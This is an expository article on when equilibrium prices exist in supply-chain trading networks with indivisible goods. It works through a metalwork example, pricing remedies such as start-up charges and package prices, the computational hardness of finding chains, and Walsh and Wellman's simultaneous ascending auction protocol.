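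A set of directions is unimodular if any independent directions in it can be completed, with whole-number directions if necessary, to a full set whose determinant is 1 or −1. Baldwin, Edhan and colleagues explain in *The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (2020) that an equilibrium exists for every group of agents whose demand moves only in the set's directions, and for every total endowment they can hold between them, if and only if the set is unimodular. The agents' values must also be concave, meaning that every bundle lying between bundles an agent can hold is a best choice at some prices. One-unit producers meet this condition because they have no whole-number choices between idle and active. Danilov, Koshevoy and Murota proved a version of the "if" half in 2001.

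Poincaré showed in 1900 that a set of directions is unimodular if each direction has at most one 1, at most one −1 and zeros elsewhere. Producers with one input and consumers who want one item have directions of this form. So do buyers who regard goods as substitutes, since they replace one good with another, one for one. Baldwin and colleagues' simplest example of a set that is not unimodular consists of (1, −1) and (1, 1), which have determinant 2 and are also the directions of T1 and the assembler.

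Baldwin and colleagues note that some unimodular sets guarantee equilibrium even though no redefinition of the goods would turn them into substitutes. In one example, five goods are arranged in a circle, and an agent may change its demand for any single good or replace a good with its two neighbours.

The "only if" half also applies to networks. Suppose a designer knows the recipes that firms in an industry use but not who will enter or with what costs. If the recipes are not unimodular, some collection of agents whose demand moves in the directions given by those recipes has no equilibrium prices. The designer can therefore rule out a general guarantee that equilibrium prices exist, but can't tell from the recipes alone whether they exist in any single case.

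### Consistent bundles

The determinant condition is hard to interpret economically. *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods* (Jagadeesan and Teytelboym, 2024) restates it in terms of substitutes and complements. Equilibrium prices may not exist when two goods are substitutes for one agent and complements for another. In the metalwork network, a lower transmission price makes T1 less willing to buy metalwork, because T1 sells the transmission, but makes the assembler more willing to buy it. Metalwork and the transmission are therefore substitutes for T1 and complements for the assembler.

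But checking pairs of goods is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym give an example with three buyers and one apple, one banana and one coconut. Each buyer would pay 3 for a particular pair and nothing for less. The first wants the apple and banana, the second the banana and coconut, and the third the apple and coconut. All the goods are complements, so no pair is inconsistent, but this market has no equilibrium. In the relaxation, each buyer gets half of its pair, for a total value of 4.5, while a whole-number allocation can satisfy only one buyer, for a total of 3.

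The inconsistency appears once somebody repackages the goods, when a fall in the price of coconuts can make one buyer sell apples and another buy them. Suppose the market sells apples, coconuts, and a bundle of one apple and one banana, with an apple at 1, the bundle at 2 and a coconut at 3. Only the buyer who wants an apple and a banana trades. If the price of a coconut falls to 1, the buyer who wants a banana and a coconut buys the bundle and a coconut and sells the apple, while the buyer who wants an apple and a coconut buys an apple and a coconut.

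If the buyer of the apple and coconut instead wants all three fruits, an equilibrium exists whatever the supply. That buyer would respond to a cheaper coconut by buying the whole bundle, with no separate apple. The matrix for the three pairs has determinant 2, and replacing the apple–coconut pair with the full set reduces it to 1.

Preferences are bundle-consistent if, for every such repackaging, any two of the packages are either substitutes for all agents or complements for all agents. Only single goods and the combinations that some agent would add or drop when one price falls need to be checked. A combination can include sales, such as buying metalwork and selling a transmission. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym prove that an equilibrium exists whenever preferences are bundle-consistent and agents want at most one unit of each good. They also prove a partial converse. If a class of preferences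 always has an equilibrium, contains an agent who values everything at zero, and still contains each agent after a fixed positive value for each good is added to that agent's valuation, then the class must be bundle-consistent.

When agents may want several units of a good, the units must also be substitutes for one another. A maker of two-shade lamps violates this condition because one shade is useless to it without a second.

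Jagadeesan and Teytelboym bring together existence results that restrict each agent's preferences separately. These results do not include Bikhchandani and Mamer's test, which depends on all the agents' values together. They also do not cover the metalwork network with a consumer who values the car at 20, because its recipes are inconsistent, even though the relaxation has a whole-number optimum.

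### When money does not simply add up

All of this assumes that surplus is additive in money, but the assumption matters less for existence than for optimality. Baldwin and colleagues separate two effects of a price increase: it makes an agent poorer, and it makes other goods relatively more attractive. To isolate the second effect, they hold each agent's satisfaction fixed and ask which bundle would reach it most cheaply. This defines a set of artificial markets, one for each way of fixing the agents' satisfaction, in which money is additive. They prove that an equilibrium exists for every distribution of money and goods if and only if one exists in each of these artificial markets.

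One of their examples is a homeowner, Martine, who plans to sell her house and buy either a plain or a luxurious one. If the price of her own house rises, she may switch to the luxurious house, which makes the plain house look like a complement to the one she is selling. But she switches only because she is richer, so this does not prevent an equilibrium from existing.

This result requires that no agent would ever run its money down to the minimum. The buyer who values a car at 20 but has only 12 to spend, with surplus otherwise additive, violates this condition, and Baldwin and colleagues point out that an equilibrium may then not exist even if each agent wants a single item. *The Structure of Equilibria in Trading Networks with Frictions* credits Fleiner and co-authors with showing that equilibria still exist in trading networks with taxes and transaction costs, under full substitutability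 and mild regularity conditions.

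## How complementary inputs can leave no equilibrium prices

Suppose the consumer in the metalwork network values the car at 12 instead of 20. The chain through T2 still costs 1 + 6 + 3 = 10, so building the car yields a surplus of 2, and no other feasible plan yields more than zero. Every equilibrium allocation maximizes surplus, so an equilibrium would have to support this plan. But metalwork must then cost at least 4 to keep T1 out, so the car must cost at least 13. The consumer will pay at most 12, so there are no equilibrium prices.

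### The car values that fail

The same thing happens at any car value above 10 and below 13. Building the car is still the best plan, and the minimum of 13 does not depend on what the consumer would pay.

If the consumer values the car below 10, it costs more to make than it is worth, so the best plan is to make nothing. Prices then have to keep every agent idle. Metalwork can cost at most 1, or the job shop would make some. A transmission can cost at most 1 + 2 = 3, or T1 would make one, and a car at most 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or the assembler would build it. The consumer goes without only if the car's price is at least its value to them, so these prices exist only for values up to 7. At exactly 10, building the car and making nothing are equally good, so equilibrium prices would have to support both plans, but no prices support either. The network has no equilibrium at any car value strictly between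 7 and 13.

The problem arises because T1 considers a sale that could never happen. Transmissions sell for 6, and T1 could make one for less. But its only possible customer, the assembler, has no use for a transmission once T1 has taken the metalwork. T1 ignores this because it treats prices as fixed. Metalwork must therefore be expensive enough to keep T1 from buying it, and a car worth 12 cannot cover that expense.

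Any group of agents that can produce a car must include the job shop, T2, the assembler and the consumer. If these four share the surplus of 2 so that none of them loses, no group can do better by trading only among its own members, so the outcome is in what economists call the core. The four could sign one joint contract and build the car, but no separate prices for metalwork, transmissions and cars would lead them to do so.

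### Half a car

The linear relaxation lets agents run at fractional levels. If the job shop splits its metalwork between T1 and the assembler, the network makes half a car, with a surplus of 6 − 1 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5. That is more than the surplus of 2 from a whole car. Equilibrium prices exist only if some whole-number plan is at least as good as every fractional one, so no equilibrium prices exist here.

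| Value of the car | Surplus from a whole car | Surplus from half a car | Equilibrium prices for metalwork, transmission and car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | −0.5 | yes, with nothing made |
| 9 | −1 | 1 | none |
| 12 | 2 | 2.5 | none |
| 13 | 3 | 3 | only 4, 6 and 13 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.5 | many |

The limits of 7 and 13 are the costs per car of extra output just below and just above half a car. If production grew smoothly from zero, T1 would at first make all the transmissions, and output would cost 7 per car, with 3 for assembly, 2 for T1's work and 1 for each of two units of metalwork. At half a car, the job shop has no capacity left. Beyond that, the assembler has to take metalwork from T1, so T2 must replace T1's lost transmissions as well as supply the additional ones. Another tenth of a car then costs 0.3 for assembly and 1.2 for two tenths of a transmission from T2, less the 0.2 saved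 on T1's work, which comes to 1.3, or 13 per car.

The first half of a car therefore costs 7 per car and the second half 13 per car, so a whole car costs 10. If a car is worth between 7 and 13, only the first half is worth making. Divisible agents would make half a car, but one-unit agents can't.

When the car is worth 12, the prices that solve the relaxation's dual problem are 3.5 for metalwork, 5.5 for a transmission and 12 for the car. The job shop gains 2.5, T2 stays out, and T1, the assembler and the consumer all break even, so each of the three may trade or not. No combination of their choices balances every market. If T1 and the assembler both trade, they both need the only unit of metalwork. If only T1 trades, nobody buys its transmission, and if only the assembler trades, nobody supplies one. If neither trades, the job shop wants to sell its metalwork at 3.5 but has no buyer.

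### Complementary inputs and a loop

Equilibrium prices can fail to exist only if the network has both a producer with complementary inputs, here the assembler, and an undirected cycle, which is a loop that appears when the direction of the arrows is ignored. In this network, the cycle forms because metalwork reaches the assembler both directly and by way of T1 and the transmission. Walsh and Wellman show that equilibrium prices exist whenever every producer has at most one input, and also whenever the network is a polytree, meaning that it has no undirected cycle.

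Removing either feature allows equilibrium prices, with the car still worth 12. If the assembler no longer needs metalwork of its own, the chain through T1 costs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and prices of 2 for metalwork, 5 for a transmission and 10 for the car support it. If the assembler still needs metalwork but T1 makes its transmission from castings, which a foundry supplies at a cost of 1, the loop is gone. The best chain then costs 7, and prices of 2 for castings, 2 for metalwork, 5 for a transmission and 11 for the car support it.

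A network with both complementary inputs and a loop can still have equilibrium prices. The unaltered network has them when the car is worth 20, and the loop created by rival lamp makers with the same recipe never prevents them. The seriousness of the problem depends on how often real networks have both features. Complementary inputs are certainly common, and *Trading Networks with Bilateral Contracts* cites evidence that modern manufacturers rely on many of them. Loops arise whenever a service such as machining or trucking is used at more than one stage of the same chain, which is probably common too.

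The published example is Walsh and Wellman's GREEDY-BAD network with the consumer's value lowered from 15 to 9. The best chain still goes through producer a5, so equilibrium prices must leave its rival, a6, no profit from producing. Both use the same cheap input. Producer a5 also needs an input that costs 5, while a6 needs a spare good that the best chain doesn't use and a contested good that the last producer needs. The spare good can cost at most 1, or its idle maker would produce it, so the contested good must cost at least 4 to keep a6 out. The last producer then pays at least 6 for the intermediate good and 4 for the contested one, so the final good must cost at least 10, but the consumer will pay only 9. The best whole-number plan yields 2 and the best fractional one 2.5, as with the car worth 12. No equilibrium prices exist when the consumer's value is between 4 and 10.

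A shared limit on capacity can also leave no equilibrium prices. *Constrained Trading Networks* gives an example in which two agents can make two trades with each other. Each agent gets 0 if both trades happen, −0.5 if neither does and −1 if only one does. These preferences are fully substitutable, so equilibrium prices would exist if the agents could trade freely. But suppose only one trade can take place, for instance because both need the same power line. The best whole-number outcome is then no trade, with a total value of −1. An even mix of "both" and "neither" uses the line once on average and has a higher total value, −0.5, so there is no equilibrium. We can think of the line as an extra input that each trade needs, which makes this another case of complementary inputs.

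### A charge for being active

If a high price for metalwork can't keep T1 out, the market can charge T1 for being active. Suppose metalwork is priced at 1, the job shop's cost, and a transmission at 6, T2's cost. T1 would gain 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 by producing, and a charge of 3 removes that gain. The best plan is then an equilibrium with the car priced anywhere from 10 to 12. T1 stays idle, so it never pays the charge.

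The charge can be smaller if metalwork costs more. With prices of 3 for metalwork, 6 for a transmission and 12 for the car, a charge of 1 is enough, and no smaller charge works. When the car is worth between 7 and 10, the charge must deter the assembler. If the car is worth 9, for example, a charge of 2 on the assembler supports the plan of making nothing, at prices of 1 for metalwork, 3 for a transmission and 9 for the car.

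Prices are then no longer anonymous, because T2 makes the same good as T1 and pays no charge. Charging both transmission makers 3 would not work, since T2 would need 9 for a transmission and T1 would profit again. One could call the charge a price on making transmissions out of metalwork, which anybody using that method would face. That sounds less arbitrary, but somebody still has to know which method to penalise and by how much.

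O'Neill, Sotkiewicz and colleagues (2001), in *Equilibrium Prices in Markets With Nonconvexities*, give a general recipe for such charges. It covers any market with linear costs, values and limits apart from some yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start up a plant:

1. Find the best plan, with every yes-or-no decision restricted to yes or no.
2. Fix those decisions at their best values, which leaves an ordinary linear problem.
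3. Solve the dual of that problem, which supplies a price for each good and a price for each fixed decision.

Once the decisions are fixed, no fractional plan can beat the best whole-number plan, so the gap between 2 and 2.5 disappears. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a participant who faces both kinds of price can do no better than carry out its part in the best plan.

They illustrate this with an example that the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1994. Two kinds of plant can meet a fixed demand. A Smokestack plant costs 53 to build and can make up to 16 units at 3 each. A High Tech plant costs 30 to build and can make up to 7 units at 2 each. The cheapest way to make 61 units uses three Smokestack plants and two High Tech plants and costs 388 in total.

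No single price per unit supports this. At 6.3125, the average cost of a full Smokestack plant, the third Smokestack plant runs one unit short of capacity and loses money, while High Tech plants profit, so any number of them would want to enter. The recipe instead sets a price of 3 per unit, plus 53 for starting a Smokestack plant and 23 for starting a High Tech plant. Every plant then breaks even. If High Tech plants received their full building cost of 30, each would make a profit of 7, and any number would again want to enter. Unlike T1's charge, these start-up payments are actually made. They account for 205 of the total cost of 388, and buyers must pay them on top of the price per unit.

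Electricity markets use something close to this, because a power station has start-up costs and usually can't run below a minimum level. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the operators of the New York grid and of PJM, the grid that began in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, asked generators to bid these costs separately. If a generator's sales did not cover them, the operator paid the difference as a lump sum. If its sales more than covered them, the generator kept the excess, even where in theory its start-up payment should have been negative. T1's charge is a negative payment of this kind. An operator that also decides which plants run has less need for such a charge to keep unwanted plants out.

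In PJM these lump sums came to about $0.30 per megawatt-hour, compared with roughly $30 for the energy itself. They matter much more to plants that run only at peak times. PJM's *Incentives for Efficient Price Formation in Markets with Non-Convexities* (2019) still treats the problem as critical, and Knörr's *Electricity Market Design* (2024) proposes further pricing rules for it.

The main drawback of the remedy is that a central operator must find the best plan before setting the charges. Azizan, Su and colleagues, who review this pricing rule, note that in such problems the operator knows the suppliers' cost functions. Walsh and Wellman's auctions run without this information. O'Neill and colleagues assume that participants report their costs truthfully, and they concede that a separate bid for start-up costs gives a generator another number to manipulate.

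### Package and personalised prices

A package price can also give the assembler a discount that T1 can't use, because the assembler needs both a transmission and metalwork while T1 needs only metalwork. Suppose metalwork costs 4 on its own and a transmission costs 6, but a broker sells the assembler a kit of both for 9. T1 can't gain by producing, and the assembler can build a car and sell it for 12. The broker pays 6 to T2 and 3 to the job shop. The discount on the kit has to be at least 1, which is also the smallest charge that keeps T1 out.

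The discount lasts only if nobody can split a kit. Otherwise a trader could buy one for 9 and sell the parts for 10. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym show that whether an equilibrium exists does not depend on how the market bundles goods. Declaring the kit a new good would therefore not help if agents could still trade the kit and its parts at prices that are the same for everybody.

The broker also has to deal in both metalwork and transmissions. The job shop gets 3 for metalwork that T1 would buy for 4, so a broker that handled only metalwork would sell to T1 as well. A broker that also bought transmissions would see that selling to T1 leaves it with a transmission and no customer. Combinatorial auctions, in which agents bid on packages, have one auctioneer handle all the goods. Relying on a single auctioneer is one drawback, and the number of possible packages is another.

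If every agent can have its own terms, supporting prices always exist. For example, the consumer can pay 12 for the car, while the job shop receives 1, T2 receives 6 and the assembler receives 3, which are their costs. Under every other plan, each agent likewise pays its value or receives its cost. All the agents are then indifferent between plans, and whoever collects the money keeps the total surplus, so the collector does best with the plan that maximises it. This works in any network and is a special case of the prices in Nisan and Segal's theorem. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Gomory and Baumol admitted in 1960 that discriminatory prices could support every efficient plan, but they did not pursue the idea.

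The collector must know every agent's cost and the whole network, and a planner with that knowledge could simply give orders. The agents also have a reason to misreport their costs, because those costs determine their payments.

### Prices that nearly clear the market

A market can instead keep one public price per good and let supply and demand differ slightly. Arrow and Hahn called prices with small excess demands a social-approximate equilibrium. The relaxation's prices of 3.5, 5.5 and 12 are a simple example, because the agents can make best choices at those prices that leave supply and demand only one unit apart for one good.

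Nguyen and Vohra (2024), in *(Near-)Substitute Preferences and Equilibria with Indivisibilities*, study a class of preferences they call Δ-substitutes, where Δ measures how far agents' preferences depart from treating goods as substitutes. They show that there are always prices at which the mismatch between supply and demand is at most 2(Δ − 1) units of each good, regardless of the size of the economy. If Δ is 1, the bound is zero and an exact equilibrium exists, even when price changes make agents noticeably richer or poorer. If Δ is 2, the mismatch is at most two units of each good.

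Their proof uses a new version of the Shapley–Folkman–Starr lemma, according to the abstract of a talk on the work, SLMath's *(Near) Substitute Preferences and Equilibria with Indivisibilities*. Under the older lemma, roughly, lumpy choices smooth out when many agents' choices are added together. A simple count gives a similar result for supply chains. Suppose each consumer wants one particular good, and take a corner of the set of plans that the relaxation allows. With n agents, n of the limits hold exactly at that corner. At most one of these belongs to each good, and the rest each fix some agent's level at 0 or 1, so there are at most as many agents at fractional levels as there are goods. The metalwork network has three goods and three agents at fractional levels, T1, the assembler and the consumer. With the same three goods and a thousand agents, at least 997 would have a whole-number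 level that is a best choice at the relaxation's prices.

This count allows a larger mismatch as the number of goods grows. Nguyen and Vohra's bound depends only on preferences and applies to each good separately, which is a considerable improvement for a long supply chain. But a bound of two units doesn't help when the job shop has only one slot to sell. In practice, someone also has to absorb the mismatch, by holding stock or by telling some buyers to wait.

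The tolerance can apply to the agents' gains instead of the quantities, as in Walsh and Wellman's approximate equilibrium. With the car worth 12, prices can support the best plan only if T1 passes up a gain of at least 1, a minimum reached at prices of 3, 6 and 12. An auction with bid steps of 0.01 allows much less slack than that, and finer steps would allow even less.

### Large markets

Now suppose there are two copies of every agent in the metalwork network, and both consumers value a car at 12. The two job shops make two units of metalwork. One T1 turns one unit into a transmission, and one assembler combines the transmission with the other unit to build a car. The surplus is 12 − 7 = 5, twice the 2.5 that half a car yields in a single copy, so no fractional plan can do better. The prices 3.5, 5.5 and 12 are now exact equilibrium prices. The job shops make a profit, and every other agent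 breaks even whether or not it trades.

| Copies of the network | Best whole-number surplus | Best fractional surplus | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 | 6.7% |
| 101 | 252 | 252.5 | 0.2% |

With an odd number of copies, no exact equilibrium exists because one copy is left over. The gap stays at 0.5 as the total grows, so it soon becomes negligible by comparison. O'Neill and colleagues point out that standard textbooks use this replication argument to justify ignoring indivisibility.

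The copies must include the scarce supplier. A thousand consumers who value a car at 12 do not help if there is only one job shop with one slot, because the relaxation's solution still includes half a car. So the argument is least useful for specialised inputs with few suppliers, where contention is most likely.

Economists often model the limit directly, as a continuum of agents who are each negligible. Their results mostly concern contracts that nobody wants to rearrange, rather than prices. *Existence of Equilibrium in Large Matching Markets* proves that a large two-sided market has a stable matching if one side regards its partners as substitutes, and that existence can't be guaranteed for wider classes of preferences. It also proves that a large market has an outcome in the core for any trading network and any preferences, even when producers have complementary inputs. *Complementary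 Inputs and the Existence of Stable Outcomes in Large Trading Networks* (Jagadeesan, 2017) studies the supply chain case directly.

The core is a fairly weak requirement, as the single metalwork network shows. With the car worth 12, the four agents who build it have a core outcome, but T1 can upset it. If metalwork sells for 3 and a transmission for 6, T1 can offer the job shop 3.40 for its metalwork and the assembler a transmission for 5.90. The job shop gains 0.40 and T1 gains 0.50. The assembler expects to save 0.10 because it assumes its metalwork is still coming. All three would accept, and the car would not get built because the job shop's only unit of metalwork would go to T1.

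Jagadeesan and Vocke (2024) call an outcome tree-stable if no loop-free set of new contracts, such as the pair T1 proposes, would appeal to everyone who has to sign. They prove that with a continuum of agents, tree-stable outcomes exist for arbitrary preferences and networks. This holds even with complementary inputs and loops, although the single network has both and has no tree-stable outcome.

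### Finding any feasible chain is NP-complete

Charges and personalised terms both start from the best plan, which is easy to find among five agents. In a large network, it may be impractical to find even a feasible plan that serves one consumer. Walsh and Wellman report that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed plan is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check.

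The proof translates a known hard problem, satisfiability, into a supply chain. A satisfiability problem consists of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and asks whether some setting of the variables makes every clause hold. Walsh, Yokoo and colleagues (2001), in *On Market-Inspired Approaches to Propositional Satisfiability*, treat the setting of a variable as a product, whose makers need licences to fail clauses. With three parts to each clause, the network can look like this:

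- For each variable there is a good, "x settled", and two producers can make it. One sets x to true and the other sets it to false.
- For each clause there are two licences to fail it, each from a producer with no inputs.
- A producer that settles a variable needs a licence for every clause in which its setting makes one part false.
- A last producer needs every variable settled, and one consumer wants its output.

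In the clause above, the producers that set x to false, y to true and z to false each need a licence. There are only two licences, so at most two of these producers can be active, and at least one part of the clause must be true. The consumer can therefore get the final good exactly when some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. The network stays small, with 1,001 producers for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

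The translation depends on both scarcity and complementary inputs. With a third licence for each clause, any setting would work. If every producer had at most one input, or the network were a polytree, solving the relaxation would find the best chain quickly.

The same network shows that deciding whether equilibrium prices exist is just as hard. Suppose every producer has an own cost of zero and the consumer values the final good at 1. In the relaxation, both producers for each variable can run at half capacity. Each clause then uses one and a half of its two licences, the last producer runs fully, and the surplus is 1 whatever the clauses are. The best whole-number plan has a surplus of 1 if some setting satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise, so equilibrium prices exist exactly when the clauses can be satisfied. Even then, the licences and the settled variables can all have a price of zero,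 which leaves every producer of a setting indifferent, so the prices don't indicate which of them should be active.

Walsh, Yokoo and colleagues translated satisfiability problems into supply chain markets and used the markets to solve them. Their general protocol could reach allocations that corresponded to satisfying assignments, but it was too slow to be practical. A simplified market with a different pricing method performed significantly better but was somewhat less economically realistic.

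## Finding the prices through simultaneous ascending auctions

Every equilibrium price so far came from someone who could see the whole network. Agents who see only the goods they deal in have to find the prices by exchanging offers. Walsh and Wellman designed a protocol for this called SAMP-SB, short for simultaneous ascending (M+1)st price with simple bidding. It combines auction rules with bidding rules, and the results depend on both.

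### One auction for each good

Each good has its own auction, and the auctions run at the same time without coordinating with one another. Agents offer to buy or sell one unit at a time, stating the most they would pay or the least they would accept. After each new offer, the auction sends its bidders an updated price quote.

The price is the (M+1)st highest of all the buy and sell offers, where M is the number of sell offers. Suppose the buy offers are 12, 10 and 6 and the sell offers are 15, 11 and 8. Ranked together, they are 15, 12, 11, 10, 8 and 6. M is 3, so the price is the fourth highest, 10.

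In effect, the rule gives the three units to the three highest offers. The sellers at 15 and 11 keep theirs, and the buyer at 12 gets the third from the seller at 8. The price is 10, the highest offer that doesn't get a unit. The auction also quotes an ask price, the Mth highest offer, which is 11 here. A new buyer would have to bid more than 11 to get a unit, because the seller at 11 would then sell.

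So the buyer at 12 trades with the seller at 8, at a price of 10. Walsh and Wellman use the same six offers in their example, but say that the buyers at 12 and 10 trade with the sellers at 15 and 11. This contradicts their rule, since those two sellers would receive 10, less than either asked.

Any price from 10 to 11 would balance this market, and the rule always gives the lowest. If two offers tie at the price, the earlier one has priority. A bidder at exactly 10 can't tell from the price alone whether it would trade, so the auction also sends each bidder the number of units it would buy or sell.

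Agents can only raise their offers, by at least δb for each new buy offer and at least δs for each new sell offer. Rising buy offers are familiar from art auctions, but rising sell offers are unusual, because a seller with unsold stock normally cuts its price. In SAMP-SB, sellers start from the lowest price that would cover their costs and raise it if their inputs become more expensive. Because quotes never fall, a producer comparing input and output prices only needs to guard against increases. The drawback is that agents cannot withdraw offers, so one that regrets a buy offer can only hope to be outbid.

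Bidding ends when no agent wants to change any offer, a state that Walsh and Wellman call quiescence. All the auctions then close together and the trades become binding. Because messages may take any length of time to arrive, no single auction can detect quiescence, and the auctions need a separate protocol to do so.

### How the agents bid

Consumers start by offering zero for each good they would like. A consumer that is winning a good does nothing. Otherwise, it finds the good that would give it the largest surplus at one step above the current price, and offers that price if the surplus would not be negative. For example, if a consumer values a red car at 20 and a blue one at 17, the current prices are 16 and 12, and the step is 1, it offers 13 for the blue car.

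Producers have to bid in several auctions at once:

- A producer opens with an offer of zero for each input.
- It offers its output at its own cost plus the estimated cost of its inputs. An input that it is winning counts at the current price. An input that it is losing counts at the ask price or at the current price plus δb, whichever is higher.
- If the estimate rises above its output offer, it raises that offer to match, by at least δs.
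- It raises its offer for an input, by δb, only if the quotes show that it is losing that input and winning its output.

(The formula that Walsh and Wellman print for the output offer omits the producer's own cost, but their proof of the loss bound includes it.)

Under the last rule, a producer does not bid seriously for inputs until it has a customer. Suppose a chain has one picker with a cost of 3, one squeezer with a cost of 1 and one consumer who values a glass of juice at 12, and both steps are 1. The picker offers a lemon at 3 and never changes that offer.

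| Stage | Squeezer's lemon offer | Lemon price and ask | Squeezer's juice offer | Consumer's offer | Juice price and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0 | 0 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 and 4 |
| Consumer bids up | 0 | 0 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Consumer wins the juice | 0 | 0 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Squeezer bids up | 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Squeezer wins the lemon | 3 | 3 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 |

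The lemon sells for 3 and the juice for 4 after eleven offers. The squeezer first passes on information about cost by offering juice at 4, based on the lemon's ask price of 3. The consumer's offer of 4 then passes back information about demand and gives the squeezer a reason to bid for the lemon.

In this chain, the equilibrium price can be anywhere from 3 to 11 for lemons and from 4 to 12 for juice, as long as juice costs at least 1 more than a lemon. The auctions end at the bottom of both ranges because, under the rules, producers offer their output at cost and each auction sets the lowest price that balances its market. The picker and the squeezer therefore break even, and the consumer gets the whole surplus of 8.

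### Two bidders for the metalwork

Producers can do better when buyers compete for what they sell. In the metalwork network, T1 and the assembler both want the job shop's one unit. With the car worth 20 and price steps of 1, the auctions open with the same quotes as Contract Net: T1 offers a transmission at 3 and the assembler offers a car at 7. One possible run from there follows.

| Event | Metalwork price | T1's transmission offer | Assembler's car offer |
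|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offers | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Consumer offers 7, and the assembler bids 1 for metalwork and wins it | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Assembler agrees to buy T1's transmission, and T1 bids 2 for metalwork and wins it | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Assembler bids 2 and then 3, and wins the metalwork back | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| T1 also bids 3, but the assembler's offer came first | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Assembler bids 6 for a transmission and gets it from T2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

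Contract Net failed because T1's first quote became a contract. In the auctions, that quote of 3 is provisional. Once T1 has a customer, it bids for metalwork, and the assembler finds that it has a rival for the unit, although neither learns who the other is. As they outbid each other, the price of T1's transmission rises until it matches T2's offer of 6. T2 made that offer at the start, so it wins the tie. T1 now has no customer and stops bidding.

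The final prices are 3 for metalwork, 6 for a transmission and 12 for the car. The chain through T2 forms with the full surplus of 10, and the job shop gains 2. The final prices are not quite equilibrium prices, since the lowest equilibrium prices for this network are 4, 6 and 13. At the quoted prices T1 would gain 1 by producing, but it stays out because it would have to bid 4 for the metalwork and would then only break even. The missed gain is within the tolerance of an approximate equilibrium, which is 2 for T1 with these steps.

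### When the auctions reach an approximate equilibrium

Walsh and Wellman prove that the auctions always stop. A producer raises its offer for an input only while its offer to sell its output is winning, and what it can get for that output depends on what consumers will pay. So no buy offer can exceed R + 2φδb, where R is the highest value any consumer has for a good, φ is the number of production stages in the longest chain, and δb is the step by which buy offers rise. In the lemonade chain, with δb = 0.01, the limit is 12.04. Each new buy offer is at least one step higher than the last, so agents eventually stop making them. Producers without inputs never change their sell offers, so the producers they supply change theirs only a finite number of times, and so on down the chain.

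The auctions stop in an approximate equilibrium exactly when no producer is left in a dead end with an input it has to pay for. The bidding rules ensure the other conditions for an approximate equilibrium. An active producer keeps bidding until it has all its inputs and never sells below cost, consumers end up within one bid step of their best choice, and the auctions match each purchase with a sale. The bound on lost surplus applies in any approximate equilibrium, so the auctions can lose more than a few bid steps' worth of surplus only if they leave a producer in such a dead end.

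Two kinds of network are free of them. One is a tree, which is a polytree with at most one consumer. Each good in a tree has a single bidder, so nobody can push up the price of a producer's inputs. A producer's cost estimate from the first quotes therefore stays correct, and the producer never has to raise its first output offer. Buy offers never fall, so a producer that has started selling its output keeps the sale. The single-path lemonade chain is an example of a tree.

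The other is any network whose producers have at most one input each, but here the bidding rule needs a small change.

### How a producer gets stuck

Suppose Alice offers a lemon at 3, Bob can squeeze it into juice at a cost of 1, and Chris will pay up to 12 for a glass of juice. A cook values a lemon at 4, and a shop sells bottled juice at 4.50. Bids rise in steps of 1. Bob has offered juice at 4, and Chris has agreed to buy it. Bob and the cook both raise their bids for the lemon from 2 to 3, and the cook's bid arrives first.

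Bob learns that he is losing the lemon and would need to bid 4 to get it. Under the standard rule, he responds in both auctions at once. The quotes still show him selling juice, so he bids 4 for the lemon and raises his juice offer to 5 to cover the higher price. Chris then switches to the shop. The cook matches Bob's 4 but loses the tie, and Bob has to pay 4 for a lemon that he can't use. The total surplus is 12 − 4.50 − 3 = 4.50. It would have been 8.50 if the cook had got the lemon.

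Bob's mistake was to bid for the lemon based on a juice offer that he was about to replace. In a variant called safe SAMP-SB, a producer raises an input offer only when its latest output offer is winning and it has no reason to change that output offer. Bob would raise his juice offer to 5, find that it loses, and leave the lemon to the cook.

Walsh and Wellman prove that the safe variant reaches an approximate equilibrium whenever no producer has more than one input. A producer bids for its input only after it has won the sale of its output at a price that covers the bid. If it wins the input, it pays no more than it bid, so it doesn't need to raise its output offer and it keeps its customer. The variant can be slower because each producer has to wait for news from further along the chain before its next bid.

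The argument fails for a producer with two inputs. An assembler that wins a transmission has capped its cost, but the price of metalwork can still rise. If it rises far enough, the assembler must ask more for the car and may lose the consumer while still committed to the transmission. Waiting for confirmation before each bid doesn't help, since the price may rise later. In 2003 Walsh and Wellman knew of no bidding rule that would protect such producers in every network, apart from useless ones such as never bidding.

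Their GREEDY-BAD network provides a published example. When the final good is worth 15, one run ends with the right chain, through producer a5, but a5's rival a6 has bought a good for 1 that it can't use. That good cost its maker 1 to produce, so the total surplus is 7 instead of 8.

Dead ends are far more harmful when the network has no equilibrium prices. If the car in the metalwork network is worth 12, the best whole-number plan yields a surplus of 2 and the best fractional plan yields 2.5. In an approximate equilibrium, the total surplus can fall short of the fractional optimum by at most the sum of the tolerances. With steps of 0.01, that sum is 0.08, less than the gap of 0.5, so no approximate equilibrium exists. The auctions always stop, so they must stop with a dead end.

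In practice, T1 and the assembler bid metalwork up to about 3.5, where the assembler needs 12 for the car. After the next raise, the consumer drops out. Either T1 or the assembler then has an input it can't use, depending on whose offer came last. There is only one unit of metalwork, so no car gets built, and the total surplus is negative.

Coarser steps can help. The run with steps of 1 that ended at prices of 3, 6 and 12 would go the same way if the consumer valued the car at 12, since the consumer never had to offer more than that. The car would get built because T1 passed up a gain of 1. But steps of 1 also raise the limit on lost surplus in this network to 8, which guarantees nothing when the available surplus is only 2.

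A producer with a choice of recipes may be winning some of the inputs for one recipe when the inputs for another become cheaper. It must then also decide whether to count the cost of the inputs it is winning as already spent. Walsh and Wellman mention several ways to handle this without settling on one.

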